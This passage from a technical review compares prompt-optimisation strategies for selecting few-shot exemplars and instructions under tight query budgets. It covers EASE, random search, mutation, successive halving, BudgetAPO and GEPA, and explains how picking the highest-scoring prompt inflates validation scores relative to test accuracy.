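A test of the components on validation error helps explain this. Halfway through the budget, Hyperband with randomly drawn prompts had 47% less error than a surrogate search that scored every prompt in full, but only 11% less by the end. Adding the surrogate to Hyperband cut the error by 21% at the halfway point and 31% at the end. The benefit of dropping weak prompts early thus shrank as the search went on, while the surrogate's predictions became more useful as scores accumulated.

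Even very small first rounds can work. The object-counting task had 140 validation questions, so the budget was 3,500 calls, and successive halving could test each of the 250 prompts on only about two questions in the first round. Successive halving still had less than half of random search's validation error on Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, though it did worse than random search on Mistral 7B.

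### Matching the number of questions to the noise

The right number of questions depends on σ, which an evaluator doesn't know before the search. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small part of the budget to measure it. Their method, BudgetAPO, rewrites instructions rather than selecting exemplars, but the same budgeting would work for exemplars.

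BudgetAPO first runs the starting prompt on 16 questions and calculates the standard deviation of the results. It then aims for a standard error of 0.10, so the number of questions is

s = (σ / 0.10)², with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30.

A σ of 0.48 gives 23 questions, and a σ of 0.23 gives 5, which the minimum raises to 10. The calculation has to use the starting prompt's σ for later candidates too, although theirs may be different.

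After the probe, BudgetAPO scores the starting prompt on the chosen questions. In each step, a second language model reads up to three failed answers and writes two new instructions. BudgetAPO scores both on the same questions and adopts one if it beats the current best. With 250 calls, the number of steps is

(250 − 16 − s) / 2s, rounded down,

which is 11 steps for s = 10 and 4 for s = 25. The search therefore tries 22 new instructions in one case and 8 in the other.

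Using the same questions throughout makes each decision a paired comparison. If two prompts tend to fail on the same hard questions, those questions lower both scores and have little effect on the difference. For two prompts with the same σ, the standard error of the difference is

σ · √( 2(1 − ρ) / s ),

where ρ is the correlation between their results on the same question. With σ = 0.48 and 25 questions, it is 13.6 points without correlation and 9.6 points with a correlation of 0.5. The chance of misranking two prompts that differ by ten points then falls from 23% to 15%, without a single extra call. Exemplar sets for the same model probably fail on many of the same questions, so their scores should benefit as well. The drawback is that the search can end up favouring prompts that suit those particular questions.

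On Gemma-4-31B, BudgetAPO averaged 71.6% over seven benchmarks. Replacing the measured size with a fixed 20 questions lowered this average by 1.8 points, and drawing new questions at every step lowered it by 1.4. Most of both losses came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On the other six benchmarks, the average losses were 0.6 and 0.1 points.

In the HotpotQA runs, BudgetAPO set the number of scoring questions to the minimum of ten, which allowed 11 steps instead of the five possible with 20 questions. Trying more candidates with less precise scoring gave the better result there, 74.3% compared with 66.1%. This is modest evidence for the rule, since each condition had only three runs.

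### When the first round costs more than the budget

A method designed for large budgets can fail completely with a small one. GEPA is an evolutionary method in which a language model rewrites prompts based on their failures. Liu and colleagues ran it with a limit of 250 calls on five open models and seven benchmarks, three times each. In 86% of these 105 runs, GEPA returned the starting prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", unchanged. BudgetAPO returned it unchanged in 13%.

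The cause was GEPA's initial validation pass, which took 300 calls on five of the seven benchmarks, more than the whole budget. On GPT-OSS-20B, GEPA scored about 60% with any budget from 100 to 300 calls, then 64.3% with 350, which was enough to complete the pass. On Gemma-4-31B, it reached 71.9% with 1,000 calls, about the same as BudgetAPO's 71.6% with 250.

So GEPA can find good prompts but needs a larger budget to begin. The tests come from the designers of a competing method, and a smaller validation set might have avoided the problem. Anyone using such a tool under a tight query limit should check how many queries its first round uses, and whether the prompt it returns differs from the one it was given. Otherwise, they could report the score of an unimproved prompt as the result of a search.

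### What a larger budget adds

Careful allocation matters less as the budget grows. In Shi and colleagues' tests with 30 instructions, successive halving beat an even split by about 15% on GPT-3.5 when the budget averaged five calls per instruction. At 20 calls each, their embedding-based methods were still about 8% ahead. At 30 calls each, or 900 in total, all methods did about equally well. The chance of finding an instruction close to the best one rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so Shi and colleagues suggest starting with a modest budget and adding to it until results stop improving.

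BudgetAPO levelled off even sooner. On GPT-OSS-20B it scored 64.9% with 100 calls and 67.0% with 150, then stayed between 65.2% and 66.4% up to 400.

The best comparison for exemplars comes from Wu and colleagues, who gained three points by giving EASE 500 prompt evaluations instead of 165, or 10,000 model calls instead of 3,300. Some of the gain may be luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to rise as the search tries more candidates. The same 10,000 calls could have scored 165 candidates on 60 questions each instead of 20, which for σ = 0.48 would lower the standard error of each score from 10.7 points to 6.2.

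Wu and colleagues estimate that a search of 3,300 calls costs $27 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and $4,224 on GPT-4 Turbo, assuming every prompt is the maximum length. That length was 16,385 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at $0.50 per million tokens, and 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, at $10 per million, so each call cost about 0.8 cents and $1.28 respectively. At the same cost per call, 500 prompt evaluations, or 10,000 calls, would cost about $82 and $12,800. If the prompt instead held five short exemplars totalling 500 tokens, the original 3,300 calls would cost about 83 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and $16.50 on GPT-4 Turbo, not counting the questions and replies.

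With long prompts, an extra question also costs less than an extra candidate if the provider discounts recently processed text, because the evaluator then pays full price for each set of exemplars only once. An evaluator who gets this discount and uses hundreds of exemplars per prompt should therefore test fewer sets on more questions than a count of model calls alone would suggest.

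## Which strategy scored highest under an equal budget?

The two broadest comparisons of exemplar searches date from 2024 and used models that are weak by today's standards. Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their own method, EASE, which learns to predict scores, came first. Wan and colleagues compared simpler strategies, mainly on Google's models, and found that random search and mutation did about equally well and that both beat every rule that chooses exemplars without testing them.

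The two studies' main results use different measures. Wu and colleagues mainly report validation accuracy, which each search optimized, and put test accuracy in an appendix. Wan and colleagues report test accuracy.

### Ten methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo

Wu and colleagues put five exemplars and no instruction in every prompt, scored prompts on 20 validation questions, and ran each method three times with a limit of 165 prompt evaluations. Their ordinary tasks come from Instruction Induction, a collection of short language exercises such as giving an antonym, translating a sentence or sorting words. All ten methods reached 100% on five of the 24 tasks with more than 100 training examples, and the main comparison uses the other 19.

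The four unfamiliar tasks are the number rule, the pig Latin variant, shifted news topics and reversed sentiment, all unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3.5's training data. The same tasks were also used to test the parts of EASE. Each task was run at six levels of corruption in the exemplar pool, giving 24 conditions.

The table shows how many sets each method could score, how many ordinary tasks it came first or tied for first on, and its average validation accuracy. The last row shows how an average random set did without any search.

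| Method | Sets scored | First or tied, of 19 | Average, 19 ordinary tasks | Average, 24 unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 165 | 17 | 81.2% | 61.1% |
| Random search | 165 | 9 | 79.3% | 46.5% |
| Mutation | 165 | 9 | 78.8% | 43.7% |
| Cosine shortlist | 165 | 6 | 68.3% | 52.5% |
| Influence scores | 165 | 5 | 72.7% | 35.8% |
| BM25 shortlist | 165 | 4 | 65.5% | 41.8% |
| Optimal transport | 1 | 2 | 54.0% | 28.1% |
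| MMD | 1 | 2 | 54.0% | 27.4% |
| Determinant (DPP) | 1 | 2 | 47.0% | 11.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | up to 165 | 1 | 50.3% | 18.3% |
| Average random set | – | – | 55.4% | 17.6% |

EASE had the highest score, or tied for it, on 17 of the 19 ordinary tasks, but its lead was small. It tied with at least one other method on nine of the 17. On the other eight it beat the next-best method by between 1.7 and 5 points, and 5 points on 20 questions is one correct answer. The cosine shortlist scored highest on synonyms, and mutation did on word sorting. Averaged over all 19 tasks, EASE beat random search by 1.9 points.

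The cosine shortlist narrows the pool to ten examples that resemble the validation questions. Its low average comes almost entirely from the addition and subtraction tasks, where it scored zero. On the other 17 tasks it averaged 76.4%, close to random search (76.9%) and mutation (76.3%).

### Unfamiliar rules and wrong labels

EASE had a much larger advantage on the unfamiliar tasks. It came first or tied for first in all 24 conditions and averaged 14.6 points more than random search, or about three more correct answers out of 20. Here are the results for the cleanest and the most corrupted pools.

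| Task | Corrupted examples | Cosine shortlist | Mutation | Random search | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number rule | 0% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Number rule | 90% | 46.7% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 53.3% |
| Pig Latin variant | 0% | 65.0% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Pig Latin variant | 90% | 65.0% | 38.3% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Shifted news topics | 0% | 43.3% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Shifted news topics | 90% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 41.7% | 53.3% |
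| Reversed sentiment | 0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| Reversed sentiment | 90% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.7% |

With clean pools, the cosine shortlist and random search scored about the same, averaging 55.0% and 54.6% over the four tasks. With 90% corruption, the shortlist averaged 45.4% and random search 35.4%. The shortlist probably helps by keeping out wrong examples, as EASE's filter does, whereas random search has to find the few good sets by luck. EASE also learns from scores.

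The 90% figure overstates the corruption on the news task. Wu and colleagues gave each corrupted article the label of another randomly chosen article, and with four topics, about a quarter of these labels would still be right. On the number rule and the pig Latin variant, every corrupted example followed the same wrong rule, so five exemplars could be consistent with one another and still mislead the model. From the clean pool to the most corrupted one, random search's score fell 52 points on the number rule and rose two points on the news task.

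### Does EASE stay ahead when the setting changes?

Random search and mutation still scored below EASE when given a larger budget. Wu and colleagues gave three methods 500 prompt evaluations on the four unfamiliar tasks, with 10% corruption. Random search's average rose from 54.6% to 57.1% and mutation's from 50.0% to 55.8%, but EASE had reached 63.3% with 165 evaluations.

EASE also led on three sets of math problems where the exemplars include written reasoning:

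| Problem set | Random search | Mutation | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 60.0% | 61.7% | 65.0% |
| GSM8K | 68.3% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| AQuA-RAT | 43.3% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

Mutation beat random search on all three, but always by less than one question. With prompts of 50 exemplars drawn from a pool of 1,000, EASE scored 68.3% on the shifted news topics, random search 55.0% and mutation 50.0%. On reversed sentiment, EASE scored 63.3%, random search 56.7% and mutation 58.3%.

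The advantage disappeared on five common classification benchmarks, most of them about reviews. All three methods had the same score on four, and on the fifth they were 1.7 points apart. EASE also lost one of four tasks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. With half the pool corrupted, it scored 35.0% on the number rule against 15.0% for random search, but 28.3% on reversed sentiment against 31.7% for mutation. Wu and colleagues also ran EASE, but not the other methods, on two versions of GPT-4 and on Gemini 1.0 Pro, so these results can't show whether the ranking holds on stronger models.

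### How equal was the budget?

Every method could test up to 165 exemplar sets on GPT-3.5, but the determinant, MMD and optimal-transport rules were each used to pick only one. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about whether diverse or representative exemplars help. On the ordinary tasks, MMD and optimal transport did about as well as one random set does on average. Random search tested 165 sets, and with only 20 questions per test, some could score well by luck. A fairer test would have scored the 165 sets that each rule ranked highest.

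It is also unclear whether the distance rules chose the sets closest to the validation questions or farthest from them, but their scores suggest the closest. With 90% corruption, random sets averaged 0.5% on the number rule and 3.6% on the pig Latin variant, while the optimal-transport set scored 26.7% and 50.0%. A rule that chose the farthest sets would tend to pick wrong examples, and a set full of wrong examples would be unlikely to score that high. This evidence is indirect, and settling the question would require checking the released code.

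Influence scoring had a different disadvantage, because Wu and colleagues reported only the score of the prompt it assembled at the end. The random sets it scored along the way were nearly equivalent to those random search used, and some were probably better than the final prompt. On a rhyming task, influence scoring ended with 70%, while random search found a prompt that scored 100%. If influence scoring had returned the best set it tested, it should have roughly matched random search on every task. The policy learned by reinforcement may have had the same disadvantage, since it also tested many sets in training.

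The comparison was fair to the cosine and BM25 shortlists, since both were random searches in a smaller pool. But their results don't show that ordinary retrieval is weak. The retrieval methods that other researchers recommend choose new exemplars for each question, which these shortlists did not do.

EASE had one small advantage, which was that its exploration weight, 0.01, was the best of four values on the pig Latin variant, one of the tasks in the comparison. The other three values lowered the average there by only one to five points, so this advantage can't explain a lead of 14.6 points over random search.

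Only the comparison between EASE, random search, mutation and the two shortlists remains valid despite these objections. Each of the five scored 165 sets and kept the best.

### Exemplars written by the model itself

Wan and colleagues built their pool from the model's correct answers to the validation questions, including the reasoning it wrote after the words "Let's think step by step". Scoring the starting prompt on the validation set already produces these replies, so the pool needs no extra labels.

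Most of their tasks had 250 questions, 50 for validation and 200 for testing. A model that gets 60% of the validation questions right supplies a pool of 30 exemplars, and there are only

30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360

ordered sets of three. A budget of 32 prompt evaluations, or 1,600 model calls, covers about one in 760 of them. In Wu and colleagues' searches the share was one in 55 million.

This method's pool shrinks as tasks get harder, and it is empty if the model gets nothing right. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, answered 29% of the test questions correctly on a task about tracking swaps among five people, which suggests a pool of about 15 replies. The replies can also contain bad reasoning, because Wan and colleagues checked only the final answer, which a guess gets right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

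### Random search and mutation on Google's models

The main tests used 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen because earlier language models did badly on them. The tasks include arithmetic, logical deduction and spotting sarcasm. The table gives average test accuracy with the unimproved instruction.

| Exemplars | Prompt evaluations in search | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
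|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.3% | 63.1% | 75.1% |
| Three random | 0 | 66.9% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
| Three nearest to each question | 0 | 66.1% | 69.2% | 81.7% |
| Three diverse (k-means) | 0 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 81.5% |
| The whole pool | 0 | – | – | 80.4% |
| Three by random search | 32 | 71.2% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Three by mutation | 32 | 72.9% | 75.8% | 82.4% |

Adding three random exemplars raised accuracy by five to eight points. Searching with 32 prompt evaluations each, random search added another three to five points and mutation another two to six. Wan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 11 of the tasks, where random exemplars scored 68.6% and random search scored 76.8%. Only the two searches have equal budgets, and the other rows show accuracy without searching.

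The choice between random search and mutation mattered much less. Mutation led by 1.8 points on PaLM 2, tied on Gemini 1.0 Pro and trailed by 0.8 points on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On PaLM 2, mutation won 18 of the 26 tasks and lost 8, but its lead could be chance because the standard error, estimated from the variation between tasks, is about one point. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, each search won 12 tasks, and random search scored higher overall because it won two tasks, identifying shapes and sorting words, by large margins.

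Wan and colleagues repeated the comparison with instructions that other methods had improved. Across all ten pairings of model and instruction, mutation averaged 0.35 points more than random search. Wu and colleagues' results slightly favor random search, which scored half a point higher on the ordinary tasks and 2.8 points higher on the unfamiliar ones.

Most of the gain came from the first half of the budget. After 16 prompt evaluations on PaLM 2, random search scored 71.3% and mutation 71.5%. The other 16 evaluations added 1.4 points for mutation and nothing for random search. This would be consistent with mutation needing several generations to outperform random search, though the differences are too small to prove it.

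The benefit of searching also depended on the benchmark. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, switching from random exemplars to random search raised accuracy from 72.1% to 72.8% for PaLM 2 and from 70.3% to 71.4% for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Wan and colleagues didn't test mutation on MMLU. They note that its validation sets are much smaller, which would make it harder to recognise a better prompt during any search.

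### Why testing beat similarity and diversity

A task called "web of lies" shows what the searches found. Each question gives a chain of statements, such as one person saying that another lies, and asks whether the last person tells the truth. PaLM 2's test accuracy on it was as follows:

| Exemplars | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.5% |
| Nearest | 60.0% |
| Diverse | 64.5% |
| Random | 65.5% |
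| Mutation | 93.5% |
| Random search | 97.5% |

One of the winning exemplars works through the statements in order and draws a conclusion after each, such as "So Ryan lies." PaLM 2 copied this pattern and rarely went wrong. With no exemplars it had done little better than guessing, so many of the "correct" replies in the pool probably contained poor reasoning. Validation scores can be used to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses, but the nearest-neighbour rule can't, because it compares only the questions, which all look alike.

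The best pattern also differs between tasks. On a sarcasm task, the best exemplars gave the answer with no reasoning, and the model followed them even though the instruction was to work step by step. Always choosing exemplars with detailed reasoning would have failed there.

The nearest-neighbour rule may also have done badly because, with about 30 exemplars to choose from, the nearest one may not be very similar to the test question. Liu and colleagues found that retrieval improved as the pool grew. In the 2026 tests by Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara, retrieval gave large gains on MathQA, where many problems are near-copies. Wan and colleagues' result therefore applies to small pools, and someone with thousands of labelled examples might find that the strategies rank differently.

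### Spending the budget on more exemplars or a better instruction

Three exemplars chosen by search scored higher than larger sets chosen without it. On PaLM 2, three exemplars chosen by mutation scored 72.9%, while ten random exemplars scored 67.8% and twenty scored 66.9%. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the whole pool scored slightly higher than three random exemplars but 2.8 points lower than three chosen by random search. On web of lies, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93% without exemplars and 52% with the whole pool.

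Wu and colleagues found some benefit from longer prompts when the search could choose the number of exemplars. Most of the best prompts EASE found used close to the maximum number allowed. On the reversed sentiment task, a limit of 50 exemplars gave 61.7% and a limit of five gave 48.3%. However, EASE chose the exemplars for the longer prompts from a pool ten times as large, which may explain part of the gain.

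Dividing a budget of 32 prompt evaluations between instructions and exemplars scored highest. Wan and colleagues first used ProTeGi, which has a second language model rewrite the instruction based on the first model's errors, and then chose exemplars by mutation.

| Evaluations for the instruction | Evaluations for the exemplars | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0 (random exemplars) | 70.8% | 72.7% |
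| 16 | 16 | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| 8 | 24 | 76.4% | 77.4% |
| 0 | 32 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

Both ways of splitting the query budget between exemplars and instructions scored higher than using it all on exemplars, by one to four points. The better split gained 3.5 points on PaLM 2 and nearly three on Gemini 1.0 Pro, more than the difference between random search and mutation on the same model. However, the budget doesn't include calls to the larger, stronger model that rewrote the instructions. An evaluator who can query only the model under test would have to use it to rewrite its own instructions, and might gain less.

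### Comparisons since 2024

In later tests, the strategies mostly rank in the same order, but the gaps are smaller. In Luo and Deshwal's 2025 tests on MMLU-Pro, the learned predictor scored highest on both models, followed by hill climbing and then random search, but only about two points separated first from third. On the smaller model, using all 32 exemplars beat random search, in contrast to Wan and colleagues' result for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

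Purohit and colleagues reported the same year that CASE beat scoring each candidate once by four points. This result also favours learning from scores, but it supports the ranking less strongly because the two methods' budgets were not matched.

EASE did less well when Schneider and colleagues limited every method to the same number of model calls, finishing only slightly ahead of random search and clearly behind successive halving. The fixed list of 250 prompts limited EASE, and halving saved calls by dropping weak prompts early. No method could save calls that way in Wu and colleagues' comparison, because every method scored each set on all 20 questions.

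## Do the winning exemplars still win on unseen questions?

Winning exemplars usually still beat a random set on new questions, but by much less than on the validation questions. Every search returns the set with the highest validation score. A set can score highest because it is good or because it got lucky with the validation questions and the model's replies, so the winning score is too high on average. The generalisation gap, which is the winner's validation accuracy minus its test accuracy, measures this excess.

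The same prompt can score differently when it is tested twice. In one of Liu and colleagues' searches over instructions, the model that wrote the candidates proposed identical text twice. The first copy scored 76.6% on the validation questions and the second scored 82.0%, because the model under test gave different replies. The search accepted the second copy as an improvement.

### The best of 165 equally good prompts

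Suppose that 165 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and that a search scores each on 20 questions. One prompt has only a 0.59% chance of getting 16 or more right. The chance that at least one of the 165 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁶⁵ ≈ 62%.

On average the best prompt gets 15.8 questions right, or 79%. The search would appear to give a gain of 29 points, even though every prompt has a true accuracy of 50%. The table gives the expected best score for other budgets under the same assumption.

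| Prompts scored | On 20 questions each | On 100 questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 73% | 60% |
| 165 | 79% | 63% |
| 500 | 83% | 65% |

These figures assume that the prompts' errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt answered its own sample of questions. In practice a search scores all its candidates on the same questions, so a hard question lowers most scores together, which doesn't help any one prompt reach the top. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same question, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the expected best of the 165 scores falls from 79% to about 71%. If all the prompts failed on the same questions, their scores would be equal and there would be no inflation.

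Even when all exemplar sets are scored on the same questions, those questions may be easier or harder than the task as a whole. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the set chosen by the determinant rule for a word-categorisation task scored 3.3% in validation and 28.7% in the test. No search had chosen that set for its validation score, so the 20 validation questions were probably unusually hard.

Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. With n candidates, the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by an average of

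(1 − h²) · w · m(n),

where w is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and m(n) is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. Take 165 candidates and 20 questions again, with independent errors. If the true accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, the winner scores about 40 points above the average candidate, and 18 of those points are real. If the standard deviation is two points, the winner scores about 30 points above average, and only one point is real.

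Mutation adds to the bias because it accepts a change only when the score rises. Suppose a swap makes a set ten points worse, and the measured difference has a standard error of ten points. The search accepts this swap 16% of the time, and when it does, it records an average gain of about five points, which is about 15 points too high.

### The test scores of ten methods

EASE ranked first on validation, but its lead is much less clear in Wu and colleagues' test scores. It had the best or joint best validation score on 22 of the 24 language tasks, including the five on which every method reached 100%. On the test questions, it was best or joint best on nine tasks, while random search, the cosine shortlist and influence scoring each were on eight. Each method's test count includes four tasks on which all ten methods scored 100%.

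EASE did better on the unfamiliar tasks, where it stayed best in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and corruption level. Influence scoring was best in two of the others and random search in one.

A count of wins doesn't show how large the changes are. The paper doesn't give averages, so the ones in the table are calculated from the task-by-task scores. The last column covers the four unfamiliar tasks with no corrupted examples in the pool.

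| Method | Sets competing for the final choice | 19 ordinary tasks, validation → test | 4 clean unfamiliar tasks, validation → test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | 165 | 81.2% → 71.7% | 63.8% → 43.8% |
| Random search | 165 | 79.3% → 70.0% | 54.6% → 35.6% |
| Mutation | 165 | 78.8% → 64.6% | 52.9% → 24.7% |
| Cosine shortlist | 165 | 68.3% → 58.9% | 55.0% → 36.9% |
| BM25 shortlist | 165 | 65.5% → 55.6% | 52.9% → 30.9% |
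| Influence scores | 1, built from earlier results | 72.7% → 67.9% | 44.2% → 31.8% |
| Optimal transport | 1 | 54.0% → 54.5% | 32.9% → 22.7% |
| MMD | 1 | 54.0% → 52.2% | 25.8% → 22.9% |
| Determinant (DPP) | 1 | 47.0% → 47.7% | 30.0% → 24.1% |

The table leaves out reinforcement learning because its validation and test scores are inconsistent. On the subtraction task it scored 0% in validation and 100% in the test, so the figures may come from different prompts.

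EASE still beats random search on unseen questions. On the ordinary tasks, it led by 1.9 points in validation and 1.7 in the test. Over all 24 unfamiliar conditions, its lead fell from 14.6 points in validation to 9.8 in the test, which is still substantial.

Mutation lost the most on unseen questions. It matched random search in validation, but its test average was five points lower on the ordinary tasks and 11 points lower on the four clean unfamiliar ones. On those four tasks, mutation's winners scored 24.7% on the test questions, while an average random set had scored 27.2% on the validation questions, so the winners may have been no better than a set drawn without any search. This may be because mutation spends most of its budget on sets close to an early winner. If that winner scored well on the 20 validation questions by luck, later swaps can improve the fit to those questions without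 improving the prompt.

### Is the small validation set to blame?

Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to their validation set, which had only 20 questions because calls to GPT-3.5 were expensive. They say that such a small set may differ from the test set and that EASE "overfitted" to it. They expect test results to improve a lot with a larger validation set, such as 100 questions.

The three rules that each submitted a single set help show whether selection caused the gap between validation and test accuracy. Easier validation questions would make every set lose accuracy on the test, while selection would cause large losses only in the searched sets. On the ordinary tasks, the three unsearched sets changed by less than two points on average, while the five methods that kept the best of 165 lost between 9 and 14. On the clean unfamiliar tasks, the unsearched sets lost 3 to 10 points and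 the searched ones lost 18 to 28.

So selection explains most of the gap, though easier validation questions probably contributed on the unfamiliar tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a set that scores 10% can't fall much. This matters less on the ordinary tasks, where the unsearched sets averaged around 50% and their scores barely changed.

Influence scoring is consistent with the same explanation. It built its final prompt from examples that had done well on the 20 questions, but it didn't pick the highest-scoring of many final prompts, and its score dropped less on unseen questions than the score of any of the five searches.

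Random search lost about as much as EASE and mutation lost more, so the results don't suggest that the small validation set hurt EASE in particular. Wu and colleagues expect an improvement with 100 validation questions, but they didn't run that search. Their prediction is reasonable, since five times as many questions would cut the standard error of each score by more than half. But with the same 3,300 model calls, the search could try only 33 exemplar sets.

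The gap also appeared when EASE chose exemplars for other models. On the four unfamiliar tasks with 10% corruption, its average fell by about ten points on each of two versions of GPT-4 and by 21 points on Gemini 1.0 Pro.

### Fifty exemplars

The gaps were larger in Wu and colleagues' searches for prompts of 50 exemplars, where 10% of the pool was corrupted.

| Method | Shifted news topics, validation → test | Reversed sentiment, validation → test |
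|---|---|---|
| EASE | 68.3% → 38.7% | 63.3% → 40.0% |
| Random search | 55.0% → 26.3% | 56.7% → 38.7% |
| Mutation | 50.0% → 12.7% | 58.3% → 39.0% |

EASE kept a clear lead on the news topics. On reversed sentiment, its lead over the next method fell from five points to one, which is well within the 3.5-point standard error of its own score.

Validation scores also greatly overstated the benefit of using more exemplars. With the same pool size and corruption level, going from five exemplars to 50 raised EASE's validation score by 18 points on the news task and 20 on the sentiment task, but its test scores rose by only three and seven points.

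Some comparisons reversed between validation and test. With a pool of 10,000 news items, filtering the pool by similarity before the search raised EASE's validation score from 55.0% to 63.3% but lowered its test score from 39.3% to 31.3%. With 100,000 items, filtering raised both scores.

### Exemplars generalise better than instructions

Wan and colleagues found that optimised exemplars had a smaller generalisation gap than optimised instructions in every combination of model and benchmark they examined. On MMLU, rewriting the instruction raised validation accuracy at least as much as choosing exemplars did, but the improvement did not carry over to the test set.

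In their results for PaLM 2 on MMLU, the rewritten instruction raised test accuracy from 65.8% to 69.7% when the prompt had no exemplars. It lowered accuracy by 1.2 points when the prompt had random exemplars, and by 0.4 points when random search had chosen them.

The difference may be partly due to how the two searches use the validation questions. The instruction-writing model reads questions that the model under test got wrong, and Wan and colleagues found that it sometimes copied them into the instruction with their answers. The prompt then contained the answers to some of the questions used to score it. The exemplars in their study also came from the validation set, but only from questions that the model under test had already answered correctly, so including them could raise the validation score only slightly.

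Wu and colleagues report similar results on two tasks, one about rhyming and one about which of two animals is larger. When EASE chose an instruction along with the exemplars, its validation score stayed at 100% on both tasks, but test accuracy fell from 97.7% to 68.0% on rhyming and from 88.0% to 59.3% on the animal comparison. On a task about the second letter of a word, however, adding an instruction raised test accuracy from 48.3% to 100%.

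Instruction searches still have this problem on newer models. Liu and colleagues took about a dozen candidates from each of 35 searches on five open models and scored them on 40 test questions. The median rank correlation between search scores and test scores was only 0.20. The selected prompt still beat the average of its rivals in 24 of the 35 cases, with a median advantage of 1.7 points. The correlation is low partly because a 40-question test is noisy and partly because most of the candidates were high scorers, which left smaller differences to detect.

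A small fall in the final prompt's score from validation to test can hide a much larger fall in its gain over the starting prompt. In two of these searches, the final prompt's score fell from 71.4% to 68.9% on HotpotQA and from 82.6% to 76.5% on CollIE, a benchmark of exact writing constraints. But the starting prompt scored 56.5% on the CollIE search questions and 67.5% on the test questions, so the search questions were harder than the test questions. The gain on CollIE therefore fell from 26 points to 9, which is visible only because the starting prompt was scored on both sets.

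### The labels behind a few-shot score

The score of a prompt with five exemplars may depend on many more than five labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that earlier research had overestimated how well models learn from a few examples, because researchers had chosen their prompts using large held-out sets. They call this practice "tuned" few-shot learning, as opposed to "true" few-shot learning, in which the few examples provided are the only labelled data available, even for choosing the prompt.

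Every search with a validation set counts as tuned by this standard. Wu and colleagues' prompts contain five exemplars, but the search also used 20 validation labels and usually had about a hundred labelled examples to choose from. Perez and colleagues argue for comparing such a method with others that use the same total amount of labelled data.

Perez and colleagues then tested how well one can choose a prompt with only five labelled examples. The task was to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 prompt wordings to choose from for each of 41 types of fact. One selection rule was leave-one-out cross-validation, which puts four examples in the prompt, scores the model on the fifth, repeats this until each example has been held out, and averages the results. They also averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples.

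Across nine models, from small versions of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the selected wordings closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one, and scored five to seven points below the best. On the largest model, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. On most of the smaller models, the wording it chose had only about a 56% chance of beating the average. For all model sizes, selection had a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13%.

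The gap between the selected wording and the best one may be somewhat exaggerated. Perez and colleagues identified the best wording by its held-out accuracy, and if they reported its accuracy on the same questions, that figure is biased upward like any other winning score. This does not affect the comparison with the average wording, where selection from five examples did poorly. The study concerns wordings rather than exemplars, and its selection rule used answer probabilities, which black-box access does not provide. With text replies alone, five questions allow only six possible scores, so many candidates would tie.

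### Getting an honest score

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen prompt once on questions that played no part in the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that choosing a prompt by its score biases that score, even though the model isn't being trained. A fresh test removes this bias, whereas in ordinary machine learning a separate test set checks whether a model has merely memorised its training data. The new score is still noisy. At 50% accuracy, a test of 100 questions has a standard error of five percentage points, and halving that takes 400 questions.

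The test set protects against an inflated score only as long as its results don't influence the choice of exemplars. An evaluator who tests ten finalists and reports the best one has used the test set as a second validation set, and needs another set for the final score.

Larger validation sets reduce inflation during the search and make a good choice more likely, but they use model calls that could have tested more candidates. Re-scoring the finalists is often a better compromise. With 3,300 calls, a search could score 125 exemplar sets on 20 questions each, then score the best ten on 80 new questions:

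125 × 20 + 10 × 80 = 3,300 model calls.

If every set were truly 50% accurate, the first-round winner would average about 78%, and the best of the ten finalists would average about 59% on the new questions. The second figure is much closer to the truth but still too high, so a final test is still needed. The procedure also requires 80 more labelled questions.

Larger test sets also make comparisons between methods more precise. Liu and colleagues re-scored finished prompts on four tasks, using between 731 and 1,000 test questions instead of 200. The typical standard error of the difference between two methods fell from 2.1 points to 1.0. Their method kept its rank on all four tasks, but its lead shrank from 11.6 points to 9.9 on HotpotQA and from 2.5 to 1.5 on CollIE.

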